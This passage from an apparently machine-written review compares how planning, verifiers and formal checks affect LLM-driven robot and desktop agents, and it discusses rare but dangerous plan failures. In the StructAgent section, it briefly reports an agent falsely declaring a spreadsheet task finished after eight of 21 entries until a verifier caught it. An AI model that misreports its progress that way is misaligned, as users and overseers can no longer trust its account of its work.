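Better images made a much larger difference. Removing the robot's wrist camera cut success from 65.0% to 30.0%, and raising the image resolution increased it from 65.0% to 83.3%. The researchers tested the planning step before they raised the resolution, when many of the robot's failures must have come from not seeing well enough. A better plan couldn't have prevented those failures, so the test had limited power to detect a benefit from planning.

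On the full benchmark of 120 tasks, the finished system succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system. Both systems used GPT-6 Astra, so the gain came from the surrounding software rather than a stronger model. That software included a specialised robot model that proposed movements for GPT-6 Astra to refine. Leaving out explicit planning is only one of many differences between the two systems and can't account for the whole gain.

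The researchers also ran 20 trials on a real arm. It stacked blocks and packed fruit in all ten trials of those tasks, arranged flowers in three of five, and completed a dishwashing task in two of five. Most failures came from misjudging positions, such as that of a small tap switch. In simulation, with the sharpest images and the most reasoning, the model's estimates of an object's position were off by a median of 7 cm, or 5.5 cm when it first moved the gripper closer.

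The study didn't test a graph with a sound search. Its separate planning step was an unchecked list from the same model, so it could repeat any mistake GPT-6 Astra would have made without it. The study also had no task that needed a plan like the 117-step one for an iron pickaxe. An agent rarely has to work out a long chain of prerequisites on a table where every object is in view.

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about learning from experience. It tested agents in 50 simulated household layouts, on tasks that included open-ended requests such as preparing dinner. One agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, could write its own control programs, and it performed better as it improved them over ten rounds of practice. The reminders in Embo-Harness mostly covered things GPT-6 Astra already knew, whereas a tested program gives an agent something new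 it can do. Such programs are closer to Voyager's skill library than to a list of instructions. *RobotAgentBench* also found that both the planner and the executor's ability to follow instructions limited success, so better movement alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

Other studies also suggest that planning remains part of the problem. In *Mind2Act World*, for instance, execution caused only slightly more than half of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Movement and perception are probably the main obstacles for the best models, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they are the only ones.

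### How the gains change with model strength

If stronger models need less help, the same system should improve their results less. StructAgent, by Wu and colleagues, a different group from the Embo-Harness team, tested this with three models. The models did tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or moving a picture between programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about robots.

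StructAgent keeps a list of what the task requires and marks each item as pending, verified or invalidated. The planner can't mark an item as verified itself. A separate verifier must first find evidence, such as an exported picture on the disk. In one task, the agent had to enter 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet and declared itself finished after eight. The check rejected this, and the agent filled in the rest.

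| Model | Alone | With StructAgent | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% | 15% |

MiniMax-M3, the strongest model, gained the least, and its gain of about 13 tasks could be chance. Qwen3.5-27B gained much more than the 9B model, although it was only slightly better when working alone. A model may need some ability to use a list of requirements or a report about what is missing, and beyond that level the benefit shrinks because there are fewer failures left to prevent. Three models from two families are too few to establish this pattern.

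MiniMax-M3's gain also varied by type of task. Its success rate rose from 61.6% to 69.7% on tasks that involve several programs, where one step often depends on a file or value from another. It fell from 76.0% to 73.8% on tasks in the Chrome browser. Even a strong model may therefore benefit on tasks with many dependencies, although its average across all tasks hardly changes.

Wu and colleagues also examined 83 of Qwen3.5-27B's failures with StructAgent. They attributed 33% to the part that clicks and types, 30% to the planner, 30% to the verifier and 7% to the environment. Adding the verifier created a new source of failure, because it sometimes accepted weak evidence or missed a step the agent had completed.

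In Minecraft, StructAgent's advantage over Optimus-1 was larger on several kinds of task with long chains of dependencies. Both agents nearly always succeeded at making wooden items, but StructAgent led by 65% to 47% on iron items and by 57% to 25% on redstone items. In one example, Optimus-1 left the planks needed for a crafting table out of its plan for a wooden pickaxe, so it ran short and had to replan. StructAgent started from a stored plan that included those planks.

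StructAgent's planner in Minecraft was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these results don't show what a stronger model would gain. Even a correct plan could fail in execution. On iron items and harder ones, the agent most often failed at the final crafting step, where the controller kept missing the right squares of the crafting grid until time ran out.

### The price of structure

The time and energy that structure requires depend on its kind. In Embo-Harness, the separate planning step lengthened the average run from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes because it required another call to a large model. A program that checks preconditions takes a fraction of a second, and GAVEL, which uses such a program to repair plans, added almost no planning time for frontier models. Search can even save energy, since Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than classical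 planners on the same tasks.

Most of the effort usually goes into writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Strong models reduce this work too, since they can draft the rules, as in La Malfa and colleagues' system. A better model can therefore make search more practical as well as less necessary, though someone still has to check the drafts.

A more serious objection is that formal planners are rigid. On a set of scheduling tasks, La Malfa and colleagues' planner made little difference to either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 arranged meetings correctly 85.3% of the time alone and 81.3% with the planner, and it solved at most about 5% of trip-planning tasks either way. Formal planners also can't account for what nobody wrote down. Byrd and colleagues' symbolic planner, for example, couldn't trade a drink for a bag.

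This objection applies mainly to systems that make every plan go through a formal planner. If a system only checks the model's plans, the model can still suggest a trade or find an unusual route, as long as the rules don't forbid it.

### A high average and a costly mistake

Gemini 3 Flash gets about 97% of its plans right on PlanBench. A household robot with that accuracy, carrying out 20 tasks a day, would follow a faulty plan about four times a week. The owner may not mind if the result is a spoon in the wrong drawer, but 97% is far too low if the robot sometimes leaves the hob on.

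Success rates in current tests can't show that serious mistakes are rare enough. If a robot succeeded in all 60 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks and rooms like those in the test. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that current demonstrations mostly cover limited tasks, short deployments or controlled settings, and don't yet guarantee safe behaviour over long tasks.

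A sound check rejects every plan that breaks a written rule, however rarely the model makes that mistake. Corrêa and colleagues used one to discard every invalid plan when they scored their models.

Checking a plan is less useful when perception is poor. A check can confirm that a robot should grip the pan by its handle, but not that the gripper will reach the handle, and GPT-6 Astra's position estimates are often off by several centimetres. If 15% of a robot's attempts fail in execution and another 3% fail because of the plan, perfect planning would raise its success rate only from 82% to 85%.

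But the 3% may include the most harmful failures. In the kitchen study, contaminated food and appliances left on came from plans the robot could carry out without any visible problem. Better cameras and steadier grippers would only make the robot carry out such plans more reliably.

A developer can prevent these mistakes without a graph of the whole household. The model can plan freely while a program enforces a few rules, for example that the hob must be off before the robot leaves the kitchen, and that a board that has touched raw meat must be washed before it is used again. This works only if someone has thought of the hazard and the robot can tell whether the hob is on. A stronger model can help by suggesting hazards and reading the scene more accurately, but the program still has to enforce the rules every time.
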